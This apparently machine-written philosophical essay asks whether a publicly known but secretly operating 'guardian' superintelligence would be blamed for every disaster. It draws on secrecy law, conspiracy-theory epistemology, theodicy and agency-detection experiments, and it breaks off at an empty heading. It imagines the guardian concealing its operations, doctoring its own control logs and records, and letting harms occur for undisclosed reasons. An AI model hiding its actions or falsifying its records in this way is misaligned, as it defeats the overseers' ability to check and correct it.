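# Conspiracy belief when a powerful actor is known to exist but operates unseen

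## The question, and three ways a guardian AI could stand towards the public

A guardian AI is an imagined superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that protects humanity and can shape events on a large scale. Writers on the future of AI have described several versions, some hidden and some ruling openly. In one version, everybody knows that the guardian exists, but its daily actions are secret. Whenever something went wrong, people would have a real and very powerful actor to suspect and no way to check whether it was responsible. The worry is that they would blame it for every misfortune, and that their suspicion would do more damage than hiding the guardian completely or letting it act openly.

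Suppose a dam fails after a week of heavy rain and floods a town. The engineers find an old crack and a spillway gate that did not open, which would ordinarily explain most of what happened. But if a guardian exists, the townspeople can reasonably ask more. Did the guardian jam the gate, perhaps to stop something worse downstream that nobody has heard of? Did it see the crack months ago and leave it alone? Was it busy elsewhere? The engineers cannot answer, because no outsider is allowed to know what the guardian did that day.

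### Three arrangements

Under full concealment, the public does not know that the guardian exists. Under partial disclosure, the public knows it exists, but its operations are secret. This is the flooded town's situation. Under open rule, both its existence and its operations are public, so the town could look up what the guardian did.

Legal writing on government secrecy has a similar distinction. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a state secret deep when outsiders have no idea that there is anything to find out, and shallow when they know that officials are withholding something and can make some estimate of what it is. Full concealment is a very deep secret. Partial disclosure is harder to classify, because Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. A deep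 secret can also be part of a publicly known practice of secrecy. One of his examples is the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Everyone knew that the government was fighting a war and kept its tactics secret, but hardly anyone had reason to expect such experiments. A guardian cleverer than everyone else would presumably have many secrets like this. The townspeople know that it acts, but they may have no idea whether wrecking dams is the kind of thing it does.

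The best-known pictures of a guardian AI fit the three arrangements only loosely. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Protector God", a nearly all-powerful AI makes people happier by intervening only where they can keep their feeling of being in control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. This falls between full concealment and partial disclosure, because the guardian's existence has become a rumour. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. This is the closest of the twelve to open rule, but if the AI kept its operations secret, it would be a case of partial disclosure, because people would know that it rules without knowing what it does.

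The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more detailed proposal in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagines a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel leaves open whether it would operate in secret. One of its built-in restraints is to avoid acts whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. That restraint would suit secrecy rather well, because the AI can apply the test without telling anybody.

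According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building an AI with reliably good values. Here the guardian is assumed to have good intentions, but the people in the flooded town have only somebody's word for it. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay from January 2026, asks under what conditions people could come to believe that a superintelligence in control of the world was acting for them. The townspeople face the same problem with their guardian.

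### The case for each

The argument for full concealment is that people can't blame a guardian they have never heard of. If a dam fails, the town blames the engineers, the council or the rain. Pozen, who mostly opposes deep secrets, grants that they do no direct damage to social trust while they stay deep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) traces a philosophical defence of concealment to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought that some acts do good only if few people know of them, and that the doctrine permitting such acts should also stay secret. The philosopher David Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". The same argument applies to a guardian. If people stop inspecting their dams when they know a guardian is watching over them, it protects people best when they don't know it exists.

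However, concealment has to last. Pozen expects a deep secret to cause more outrage than a shallow one when it comes out, because people feel duped. He also thinks insiders who object to a deep secret are more likely to leak it, because they have no quieter way to win the argument. Exposing a guardian could also make people suspicious of every past disaster.

Partial disclosure avoids that central lie and gives people someone to address. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whom Pozen follows here, point out that citizens can at least challenge the keepers of a secret they know about. The town can demand an inquiry, or ask the guardian to watch its dams more closely. Partial disclosure also does fairly well on Immanuel Kant's test, the best-known principle against secrecy. Under this test, a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive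 being public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but that doesn't make the raid unjust, and the general rule that police may plan surprise raids can be public. A guardian could likewise publish its rules and keep its operations secret. Thompson argues that secrecy is justified only if the rules governing it are public, though *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* disputes his account.

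Partial disclosure cannot easily clear the innocent, including a guardian that had no part in an event. American authorities sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a requested document exists, because either answer would give away what they are protecting. A guardian would face the same difficulty every day. If it truthfully denied involvement in every disaster it had not caused, its silence about the rest would reveal which ones it had caused. To protect even a few real operations, it has to stay silent about everything, including a dam that failed because of rain and a bad gate, and this leaves every event open to suspicion.

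Under open rule, the inquiry can check the guardian's record for the day. If the record shows nothing near the dam, the inquiry can answer the accusation that the guardian jammed the gate. Openness also brings in criticism and outside knowledge, and their loss is one of Pozen's main complaints about secrecy in general. But enemies can read the record too, so any operation that relies on surprise fails. The people checking the record are also less intelligent than the guardian that wrote it. Open rule helps only if they can verify the record in a way the guardian could not fake, and it is not obvious how they could.

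### Two questions and two kinds of blame

Would people blame the guardian for everything, and would that be worse than what happens under the other arrangements? A yes to the first question does not settle the second. Some people will always blame something else, so the first question is better put as how many people would blame the guardian, for what share of misfortunes, and how firmly. The second requires a comparison with a world in which dams also fail and people also want someone to blame. If they have no guardian to accuse, they may accuse the mayor, the engineers, or an unpopular minority, all of whom are much easier to hurt than a superintelligence. Blaming the guardian for nearly everything might therefore do less harm than the accusations it replaced, but people might also blame the guardian and go on accusing the others.

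People can blame a guardian for causing a harm or for permitting one it could have prevented. A record of the gate's controls might show that the guardian never touched them, which would rebut the charge of causing the harm but not the charge of permitting it. Tegmark's Protector God is so powerful that it usually could have prevented the harm, so people can argue only about whether it should have, much as believers have long argued about God. In that scenario, the AI deliberately lets some things go wrong, because constant rescue would destroy people's feeling of control. Goertzel's Nanny is only moderately superhuman, so it could more often plead that it did not know about the harm or could not get there in time.

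This complicates the case for open rule. The same public record that shows the guardian didn't jam the gate may also show that it noticed the crack in March and decided to do nothing. Openness would probably reduce false accusations that the guardian caused harm, but it could well increase accusations that it allowed harm, and accusers could cite dates from the record.

### Belief in a plot, and readiness to believe in plots

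A conspiracy belief here means the belief, true or false, that a powerful actor secretly caused a particular event. Nera and Schöpfer (2023), in *What is so special about conspiracy theories?*, find that psychology's usual definitions also take no position on truth, and that they all require a group acting deliberately, in secret and with ill intent towards others. These definitions would exclude an accusation against a guardian, which is a single actor and, by stipulation, benevolent. The broader definition used here requires neither a group nor ill intent. Most existing studies, however, asked people about malicious groups, so their results need some care when applied to a lone guardian.

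Nera and Schöpfer also separate conspiracy beliefs from belief in conspiracy *theories*. The belief that Al Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a conspiracy belief. The belief that the Bush administration did is also a conspiracy theory, because it adds that the public meets a deceptive official story everywhere they look, and that this story serves a harmful and selfish plan. Under full concealment, someone who insisted that a hidden intelligence was steering events and that the authorities were lying about it would sound like a conspiracy theorist, but would be wrong only about the motive. Under partial disclosure, there may be no official story about the dam, only a refusal to comment. Accusing the guardian is then a conspiracy belief but not a conspiracy theory, closer to suspecting a known gang of a robbery.

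A townsman who says the guardian should have fixed the crack is blaming it for allowing harm, without alleging that it secretly caused any.

Conspiracy mentality is a trait of the person, not a belief about a particular event. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a general susceptibility to explanations based on conspiracy theories and introduces a questionnaire to measure it. *An examination of the factorial and convergent validity of four measures* (Swami, Barron and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the widely used five-item version. Respondents say how certain they are, from 0 to 100 per cent, that politicians usually hide their motives, that government agencies watch all citizens closely, that secret organisations strongly influence political decisions, that apparently unconnected events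 often result from secret activities, and that many very important things happen that the public never hears about.

In a world with a known secret guardian, the last of these is true, and one or two of the others are close to true. A well-informed, unsuspicious person would therefore score high. The questionnaire could perhaps still rank people against one another, but a rise in the average score after the guardian's announcement would be very weak evidence that people had become more paranoid.

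*Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (2024) points out that someone can score above the midpoint on the questionnaire without accepting any specific conspiracy theory, although scores and belief in such theories correlate strongly. It also argues that each probably influences the other. If so, a guardian could raise suspicion in two ways. News of its existence might make people readier to see plots in general, or accusations about one dam after another might gradually give them a suspicious outlook.

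### Corrosion

Suspicion is not harmful in itself, and some of it would be correct. Corrosion is the social damage that it does, and it has five measures:

1. False accusation, meaning that people hold the guardian or its supposed helpers responsible for things they did not do. Accurate accusations don't count.
2. Lost cooperation, as when a family ignores the next flood warning because they think the guardian is behind it.
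3. Spillover, which is distrust that spreads from the guardian to people and institutions with no part in its acts, such as the dam's engineers or the weather service.
4. Passivity. People stop voting, inspecting or repairing because they believe that something else decides the outcome.
5. Violence against anyone or anything that people connect with the guardian.

Research on ordinary conspiracy beliefs gives some reason to watch for all of these. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that people who endorse conspiracy theories have lower trust in democratic institutions and may be less likely to follow health guidance in a crisis. In surveys, strong belief in certain theories, including antisemitic ones, is associated with greater acceptance of political violence, and one survey found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality were more likely to approve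 of harassing scientists. The evidence on passivity is mixed. The review *Why conspiracy theories matter* lists lower political engagement among the consequences, while POST notes that believers vote less in some studies and are more active against elites in other settings. Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who already distrust institutions may be the ones who take up the theories.

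Goertzel's essay illustrates how violence might start. One critic asks whether the Nanny's developers would secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel replies that they would have good reason not to, because others who suspected it would probably capture and torture them for the password. His remedy is to build the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process. Suspicion alone would be enough to endanger the developers, whether or not they had written the override, because a crowd can find them even if it can do little to a superintelligence.

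### Why the evidence is indirect

No guardian AI exists to study. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), the speaker described superintelligence as a future development that almost all the field's leaders expect in their lifetimes, and no system built since has anything like a guardian's power over events. The available evidence covers only parts of the problem: how readily people see a mind behind an accident, whom they blame, and how they react when someone admits to keeping a secret. Intelligence agencies are the closest real case of a known body with secret operations, but their staff are human and nobody thinks they could have prevented every dam failure.

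Full concealment would be the hardest of the three arrangements to study even if guardians were common. Pozen observes that researchers can examine deep secrets only after they have come out, and can never be sure how those compare with the ones that remain unknown. The known cases are therefore those in which concealment failed, and they probably make hiding look more dangerous than it is.

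## What it is reasonable to suspect when a hidden power is real

Most philosophical arguments against conspiracy belief depend on nobody being clever or powerful enough to do what the believers allege. Once a guardian exists, that is no longer true, so each of those arguments needs to be checked again.

### Popper, Pigden and the Homeric gods

The philosopher Karl Popper began the modern debate in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where he attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Popper thought this view was a religious superstition in secular form. As Hesse and Weidemann summarise his comparison in *Conspiracy Theories and Religious Worldviews* (2025), Homer's gods plotted in secret and settled the course of events, and conspiracy theorists now give powerful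 groups of people the same role. Popper objected that although people do plot, their plots rarely succeed, because actions have consequences that nobody intended.

In *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, Charles Pigden (1995) accepts Popper's refutation of the conspiracy theory of society but says that no sane person holds that theory. As Popper states it, plots explain every social event, plotting is enough to bring an event about whatever means the plotters have, and the result is exactly what they intended. Even people who believed in the Elders of Zion, the Jewish cabal invented in a notorious forgery, imagined them as rich and influential, since nobody would have feared a few poor old men plotting in a Brooklyn bar. Politicians who see plots everywhere spend their time trying to foil them, so they must think that plots can fail. Homer's gods don't fit the theory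 either, because they split into factions over Troy and got in each other's way, and the result was often something neither side had wanted.

Pigden claims only that conspiracies, successful or not, are often among the causes of events, so a theory isn't wrong just because it mentions one. The English revolution of 1688 succeeded through several interlinked conspiracies, including one by officers of James II to desert him. The Soviet hardliners' failed plot to overthrow Gorbachev brought down the state they were trying to save.

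Popper's point about failure is based on human plotters, so it is weaker if one actor really can steer most events, though it is hard to say by how much. A superintelligence would foresee more of the consequences of its actions, but perhaps not all of them, since many come from millions of people reacting to one another. The theory Popper attacked would still be false, because gates would still rust and rain would still fall without anybody's orders. But a similar theory would be true, because if the guardian can stop most disasters, then it allowed most of the disasters that happen.

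Pigden's position still holds, but it becomes much less useful. He wants people to judge each theory on its details. He thinks it is fair to dismiss one if, for example, the supposed plotters didn't know each other, were too stupid to think of the plan, or lacked the resources to carry it out. None of these grounds applies to the guardian, because it needs no partners and people suspect it precisely for its intelligence and resources. The people of the flooded town could follow Pigden's advice exactly and never reach a conclusion about their dam.

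Pigden is also right that officials have a habit of dismissing allegations by calling them conspiracy theories. During the Spycatcher trial in the 1980s, the British Cabinet Secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, called an allegation about the secret service a very ingenious conspiracy theory, as if that were a reason to think it false. Pigden thinks the allegation was probably true. After a guardian's existence became public, this answer would sound absurd, and the guardian's spokesmen would need a better one.

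### Keeley's widening circle

*Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) makes the best-known argument for eventually giving up on a conspiracy theory. Keeley doesn't object that such theories are unfalsifiable. Physicists can insist on falsifiable theories because the things they study, such as neutrinos, don't try to mislead them. Conspirators do, so someone investigating a plot can reasonably expect missing evidence and false leads.

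The fault Keeley finds in conspiracy theories emerges over time, as each failed search for evidence forces the believer to add another institution to the plot. His main example is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. According to one theory, the federal firearms bureau had been watching the bombers, hoped for a dramatic last-minute arrest, lost track of them and covered up its blunder. At first this requires only a handful of liars. When the FBI investigates and reports no such thing, the believer has to conclude that the FBI is lying too, and so are the reporters who presumably found the evidence and printed nothing. People depend on such institutions for most of what they know (hardly anyone has personally checked that gold is an element), so a believer who keeps adding to the plot ends up with no grounds for believing anything. Keeley sets no exact limit, but he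 thinks people have to watch a theory over time and drop it when it demands more distrust than they can accept.

He also argues that bureaucracies leak and that no small group could control a modern society, because it contains too many people with their own aims.

Both arguments depend on the conspirators being people. Suppose that the dam's engineers, the local newspaper and a parliamentary inquiry all report that the gate rusted. A townsman can still suspect the guardian without calling any of them a liar, because the guardian could have altered the gate's control log before anyone opened it. The guardian would be the only suspect, and nobody else would need to have known, so nobody else could leak it. Keeley wouldn't count this as a conspiracy, since he treats a conspiracy of one as the act of a lone agent.

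The distrust doesn't go away, however. The townsman believes that the engineers are honest but doubts every instrument they read. If an engineer's neighbours think she is lying, she can at least try to show that she isn't. Her honesty doesn't help if they think she has been fooled by something far cleverer. This would be an odd kind of spillover, in which people ignore the next flood warning from a weather service they like.

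Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, turns Keeley's argument into a rule. Events leave traces, and a complicated plot leaves a great many. Preparing the Twin Towers for demolition, for example, would have taken weeks or months, and someone in the buildings would surely have noticed. The longer a search finds nothing, the more cunning the believer has to imagine the plotters to be. Boudry therefore proposes rejecting any hypothesis that fits the evidence only if the conspirators are "preternaturally smart and powerful".

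This rule seems good for the world as it is, but it would stop working once the guardian's announcement made the existence of a preternaturally smart and powerful agent official. Boudry already makes a similar allowance for dictatorships, where investigators can conclude less from missing evidence because the people in power can silence witnesses. A guardian with worldwide surveillance, like Goertzel's Nanny, could make even the freest country as closed as a dictatorship, but only about the guardian's own actions.

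One part of Keeley's case still applies when the hidden power is real. Conspiracy theorists collect what he calls errant data, facts that an official account doesn't explain or that contradict it. He replies that even the best theory should leave some data unexplained, because witnesses misremember, reporters make mistakes and some of the data are false. A theory that explains everything is suspect for that reason alone. "The guardian did it" explains all the errant data at every dam, and this should count against it even when the guardian is real.

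The guardian's motive is also hard to determine. Pete Mandik's *Shit Happens* (2007) argues that conspiracy theories explain events by somebody's intentions when rival intentions are especially hard to rule out. If the guardian jammed the gate, it may have wanted to drown a laboratory, delay a war or find out how the town copes with floods, and the mud left behind fits all three motives equally well.

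### Basham's case for staying suspicious

Lee Basham, another philosopher, thinks that critics of conspiracy theories trust public institutions too easily. Schönbaumsfeld (2024), in *Partners in crime?*, sets out Basham's argument and then attacks it. Basham says that where the vital interests of powerful people are at stake, the public has little positive reason to trust its sources of information, and past deceptions give it plenty of reason for suspicion. He concludes that people should be agnostic even about a worldwide conspiracy. A plot that never came out would not be known, so pointing out that all the known plots came out doesn't answer him. Boudry admits that this selection effect is real.

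Basham and M R. X. Dentith, from the same camp, also claim that a democracy needs conspiracy theorising to function. Dentith adds that people who take all their examples from cranks will conclude that conspiracy theories are cranky. Hesse and Weidemann broadly agree, and point out that journalists who dismissed every unproven plot would never have exposed Watergate or Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests.

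Schönbaumsfeld answers that Basham's argument undermines itself. The public knows about Watergate because reporters and official bodies uncovered it, so nobody can cite Watergate to show that such sources are never trustworthy. She compares this to the familiar mistake of concluding that the senses could always deceive us because they sometimes do. A square tower may look round from a distance, but people know it is square only because they trust their eyes up close.

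She adds that a mere possibility is no reason for doubt, and borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Klein. A bystander suggests that the man in front of you is a magician's dog, transformed into the man's exact double. You can ignore this unless you have independent grounds to think the magician has the ability, opportunity and motive to do it.

Under partial disclosure, everyone has independent grounds to believe that the hidden power had the ability to act, and usually the opportunity as well. Suspecting the guardian of wrecking a dam is therefore no longer like suspecting the magician. But Schönbaumsfeld also says that ability, opportunity and motive together prove nothing if there was no crime. If a pathologist finds that a man killed himself, it doesn't matter that his brother had every reason to murder him. In the flooded town, however, the guardian might have been able to deceive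 whoever investigated the dam.

Her argument about self-undermining still works against the most extreme suspicion. Somebody who thinks the guardian forges all the evidence has no reason to believe the announcement that a guardian exists, which reached them through the same newspapers as everything else. Suspicion makes sense only when it is local, as when people doubt a particular dam or control log while relying on much that they don't doubt.

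The guardian's existence probably strengthens Basham's position more than any of the others. His agnosticism looks excessive in the ordinary world, but it would be a sensible first reaction to an event that involved the guardian's known interests. Still, an agnostic does not accuse anyone, and whether the chance of guilt is one in two or one in a hundred makes a large practical difference.

### What missing evidence is worth

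Boudry gives the standard rule from probability theory that failing to find evidence counts against a hypothesis if the hypothesis made it likely that the evidence would turn up. If the guardian can hide its traces perfectly, investigators will find nothing whether or not it acted, so finding nothing makes the suspicion neither stronger nor weaker.

Believers in God have used the same reasoning. Rasmusen's *The Concealment Argument* holds that the lack of decisive proof is what Christianity implies if God conceals himself, and so is no evidence against it. That seems correct, but the lack of proof is no evidence in favour either. We would expect to find no trace of the guardian at the dam whether the guardian or rust did the damage. Suspicious people are apt to miss that a lack of proof doesn't support their suspicion. Keeley describes conspiracy theorists who treat every piece of evidence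 against the plot as a sign of how badly the plotters want to hide it.

Atheists often say that denying God is like denying that a teapot is floating in outer space. The Secular Frontier's *Absence of Evidence, Evidence of Absence, and the Atheist’s Teapot* (2011) includes the abstract of Brian Garvey's objection to this comparison. He argues that people who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, but an atheist needs some other explanation of why the universe exists and is the way it is. The town can still make a similar argument, that anyone who says the guardian didn't wreck the dam needs another explanation of why it failed.

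Suppose a powerful guardian is known to exist but acts unseen, and a dam fails and floods a town. There is usually an ordinary cause, in this case rain, an old crack and a bad gate. This doesn't prove the guardian innocent, because it might have picked a dam that was already weak. But even if it can hide each act, it may find it difficult to hide the effect on how often dams fail. Engineers know roughly how often they failed before there was a guardian. If they fail no more often now, the guardian is probably not wrecking many of them, unless it also prevents about as many failures as it causes.

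### An invented example: factory explosions

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that before any official acknowledgement, a sensible person thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a guardian exists, and that if it does exist, it causes 1 in 100 factory explosions. If a factory then blows up, the chance that a guardian did it is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is low enough to ignore.

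Now the government acknowledges that the guardian exists. The chance that it exists rises to 1, and the chance that it caused this explosion rises to 0.01. Reasonable suspicion is now a thousand times stronger, although nobody has learned anything new about the factory or become more paranoid.

The guardian's spokesman denies responsibility. He would say the same whether or not the guardian was guilty, so the figure stays at 0.01.

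Next, investigators publish a full record of what the guardian did that day. If the guardian were guilty, such a record would show it 90 per cent of the time, but this one shows no sign of guilt. The chance that the guardian was guilty and the record clean was 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance that it was innocent and the record clean was 0.99. The suspicion therefore falls from 0.01 to 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.99), or about 0.001. If officials instead withhold half the record, and what is left would reveal guilt only 45 per cent of the time, the suspicion falls only to 0.0055 ÷ (0.0055 + 0.99), or about 0.0055.

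Out of 10,000 factory explosions, the guardian causes about 100, but without records nobody can tell which. Someone who blames the guardian every time makes about 9,900 false accusations, while someone who never blames it is wrong about 100 times. It is still correct to say that the guardian blows up factories, as long as one doesn't name a particular factory. Full records for every explosion would expose about 90 of the 100 and leave 10 hidden among some 9,900 accidents. With half the records withheld, 55 would stay hidden.

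These results depend heavily on two of the invented numbers. The first is the 1 in 100, which outsiders don't know under partial disclosure. Someone who thinks the guardian causes 1 explosion in 5 will start from a suspicion of 0.2, and no engineer's report on a single factory can show that this is too high. The guardian could publish the yearly total of explosions it causes without identifying them. This would reveal fairly little, and people who believed the total could at least argue from the same number.

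The second is the 90 per cent figure, which assumes that the guardian can't doctor its own record. If it can, a clean record is no better evidence than the spokesman's denial, and the suspicion goes back to 0.01.

Suspicion can also reasonably depend on the guardian's motives. Suppose people can work out from its published rules that half of the explosions it causes are at plants making ingredients for chemical weapons, and that only 1 in 100 accidental explosions happen at such plants. If one of these plants blows up, the chance that the guardian did it is about 1 in 3. For any other factory, the chance is about 1 in 200, even if no record is published. People could then reasonably suspect the guardian strongly of a few explosions and hardly at all of the rest. Published rules would clear the guardian of most explosions slightly better than a half-withheld record does, but they would also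 help an enemy guess which explosions were deliberate.

### Providence and the hidden God

Like religious believers, the people in this example live under a powerful agent that they are told is good but whose actions they can't see. In *Is a belief in providence the same as a belief in conspiracy?*, Keeley (2018) compares the two beliefs. Providence is the idea that God has a plan for the world, perhaps one that nobody can know, and intervenes to carry it out. This makes God a behind-the-scenes agent, rather like a cabal of bankers. Keeley also notes some apparent differences. Believers say that God is good, whereas most alleged cabals serve themselves, and conspiracy theorists claim to have reasons for their belief and not just faith.

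He had raised another difference in an earlier paper, *God as the Ultimate Conspiracy Theory* (2007). According to Hesse and Weidemann, he doubted whether "conspiracy" is the right word for one being that acts alone. They agree, but they don't think a conspiracy needs bad motives, and cite the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler as one with good motives. They also point out that the CIA can conspire although everybody knows it exists. The guardian is like God in being single and supposedly good, and like the CIA in being known to exist while operating in secret.

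Keeley wrote in 1999 that he knew of no popular conspiracy theory about people secretly doing good and hoping desperately that nobody would find out. The official account of the guardian would be such a story. People used to conspiracy theories about bad motives might well add those motives to it.

Philosophers of religion have also asked why a good God would stay hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* describes J. L. Schellenberg's argument that there is no perfectly loving God, because some people don't believe in God although they are capable of a relationship with him and aren't resisting one. Schellenberg argues that a perfectly loving God would not leave them in that position. The argument applies most directly to full concealment, where people who would gladly have worked with the guardian never get the chance.

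Under partial disclosure, the guardian hides only its operations, but a smaller version of the argument remains. Suppose the town blames an engineer for the dam's failure. The guardian knows that rust was the cause and could clear her with one sentence, but it says nothing. Either it has a reason or it doesn't care enough about her. It does have a reason, since it has to stay silent about everything to protect its real operations. Outsiders can understand this reason and can tell when it no longer applies. It may excuse silence about last month's flood, but hardly about one forty years ago, now that everyone involved is dead and the methods are obsolete.

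The encyclopedia also describes Stephen Maitzen's argument that atheism explains the uneven distribution of unbelief across populations better than theism does. People could look for similar unevenness in how the guardian acts. If dams in its makers' home country almost never failed while dams elsewhere failed as often as before, the pattern would count against impartial benevolence, even if each failure had an innocent explanation.

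### The harms it allowed

The explosion example has so far covered only accusations that the guardian caused harm, but accusations that it permitted harm are much more likely to be right. The guardian did not cause 9,900 of the 10,000 explosions. Suppose, again inventing the number, that it could have prevented nine in ten of those. Then it permitted 8,910 explosions. With nothing else to go on, someone who says that it could have stopped a particular explosion and didn't will be right about nine times in ten, compared with one time in a hundred for someone who says that it caused the explosion. A complete record would confirm that an able guardian permitted most of the preventable harms, so people could dispute only its reasons.

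This is the old problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God allows suffering. Religious philosophers have worked out several replies, and some of them apply better to a guardian than to God.

The guardian's simplest reply is that it was unable to help. Believers in an all-powerful God can't easily give this reply on God's behalf, but a guardian as limited as Goertzel's Nanny can give it, and outsiders could check it if they had the record. But each time the guardian truthfully says this, it also reveals a limit of its powers to its enemies, so a secretive guardian would have to use its best defence sparingly.

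Another reply appeals to human freedom. If God prevented every bad result, people's choices would hardly matter, and Tegmark's Protector God holds back for a similar reason. This works reasonably well for a town whose council spent the dam's repair money on a stadium, but badly for the child downstream, who had no part in that choice. Preserving freedom also doesn't require secrecy. The guardian could announce that it never repairs dams, and councils would then know they had to inspect them. If it kept quiet about its policy and people stopped inspecting because they assumed it would step in, it would share the blame for what followed.

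The last reply is that God has reasons people cannot grasp. Hesse and Weidemann outline this view, which philosophers call sceptical theism. If a being infinitely superior in knowledge and goodness exists, people should expect some suffering to look pointless to them, so its looking pointless is no evidence against God. The part about superior knowledge applies fairly well to the guardian. A strong chess program sometimes gives up a piece for a reason its opponent sees only ten moves later, and a superintelligence might let a factory burn for a reason nobody alive could follow. But the townspeople can't trust the guardian's aims the way chess players trust that the program is playing to win.

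Appealing to hidden reasons of this kind means that the guardian's good works no longer count as evidence of its goodness. If an explosion that looks cruel may be kind, then a cure that looks kind may be the first step in something cruel, and people can't tell which. Those who hate the guardian and those who adore it become equally safe from refutation, since both have agreed that appearances are not evidence. A family that thinks the coming flood may serve some hidden purpose also has less reason to fill sandbags, and passivity is one of the harms on the list.

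Sceptical theists might answer that people don't need to understand God's purposes to know their own duties, and the family could fill the sandbags for the same reason. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of evidence.

Unlike God's defenders, the guardian can set a date for revealing its secrets. It could seal its reason for letting the dam fail and open the file in thirty years. If an ordinary engineer could then follow the reason and check it against what happened downstream, people would have some grounds for trusting the files that were still sealed. Opening the file would not help them if only another superintelligence could follow the reason.

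## Experiments on seeing an agent behind events

On the invented figures for factory explosions, a sensible person would suspect the guardian of causing about 1 explosion in 100. A well-known psychological theory suggests that real people would suspect it of causing many more, because humans evolved to see agents (people, animals or anything else that acts on purpose) where there are none.

### Why false alarms might pay

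Psychologists call the tendency to see agents where there are none hyperactive, or hypersensitive, agency detection. Justin Barrett is the idea's main advocate. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, illustrate it with the sound of a branch breaking in a dark forest. Somebody who hears it might run from nothing, which wastes a little energy, or ignore a real predator, which may kill them. Because the second mistake is so much worse, natural selection should have favoured people who often made the first.

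Suppose, with invented numbers, that ignoring a predator does 100 times as much harm as running when there is none. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101. If the chance is 1 in 50, a person who always runs will be wrong 49 times out of 50 but will still suffer less harm on average than a person who never runs.

Barrett used the theory to help explain religion. In his account, people first sense that something is there, then use their ordinary ability to reason about minds to attribute beliefs and wishes to it. The same two steps could lead someone who hears a bang at the dam at night to conclude that somebody jammed the gate.

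But the arithmetic is about what people should do, not what they should believe, since a person can run from a bush while thinking that it was probably the wind. The argument also holds only if false alarms do little harm. Grumbling that the guardian wrecked the dam does the grumbler almost no harm, but a family that ignores the next flood warning because of it could drown. Even if the theory is right about forests, it predicts harmless accusations of a guardian much better than harmful ones.

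### Thinking mountains and chasing triangles

If the theory explains conspiracy belief, people who see intentions more readily should also believe more conspiracy theories. Douglas, Sutton and colleagues (2016), in *Someone is pulling the strings*, tested this in two online studies, of 202 and 330 people. They measured the tendency to see intentions with a 15-item questionnaire about the minds of non-human things, including a question about how much free will the average mountain has. They also used a 90-second cartoon of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, taken from a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, and asked participants to rate how conscious and purposeful the shapes seemed. Participants also rated well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the attack on the Twin Towers was a government plot.

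People who credited more things with minds on the questionnaire tended to believe more conspiracy theories. The correlation was 0.35 in the first study and 0.41 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the cartoon, it was only 0.17 and 0.22. Squaring these correlations shows that questionnaire scores shared 12 to 17 per cent of their variation with conspiracy belief, and cartoon scores 3 to 5 per cent. In the second study, belief in paranormal things such as telepathy correlated with conspiracy belief more strongly than either measure, at 0.52. After Douglas and colleagues controlled for paranormal belief, questionnaire scores still predicted conspiracy belief, but cartoon scores did so only marginally.

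The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.11 in the first study, 0.25 in the second), which is odd if both measured the same quick tendency to see agents. The questionnaire may be closer to a measure of people's general outlook, because it asks about things like whether a mountain has free will, which people don't decide instantly.

These correlations also indicate which people are more likely to blame a guardian, but not how many would. On a scale from 1 to 7, conspiracy belief averaged 2.75 in the first study and 2.40 in the second, so participants mostly leaned towards rejecting the theories.

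Hart and Graether, in *Something's Going on Here* (2018), measured several traits in samples of 422 and 831 American adults. Participants watched short films of two triangles, which moved at random in some films and as if they had goals in others, and judged how much the triangles were acting on purpose. These judgments correlated with conspiracy belief at only 0.10 and 0.06, and the relationship disappeared when Hart and Graether controlled for the other traits. The strongest predictor was schizotypy, a personality trait that combines suspicion of other people with odd ideas and perceptions (0.42 and 0.47), followed by the belief that the world is a dangerous place (0.36 and 0.38). A tendency to find depth in meaningless sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", also predicted conspiracy belief better than the triangle judgments did.

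Hart and Graether acknowledge that their triangle test was a rather indirect measure, which may have hidden part of a real relationship. Still, their results suggest that the first people to accuse a guardian would be those who already expect harm from others. Announcing the guardian might add to their number, because a government that reveals a secret superintelligent protector also tells people that they needed one, and some may conclude that the world is more dangerous than they had thought.

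### Experiments that found no bias

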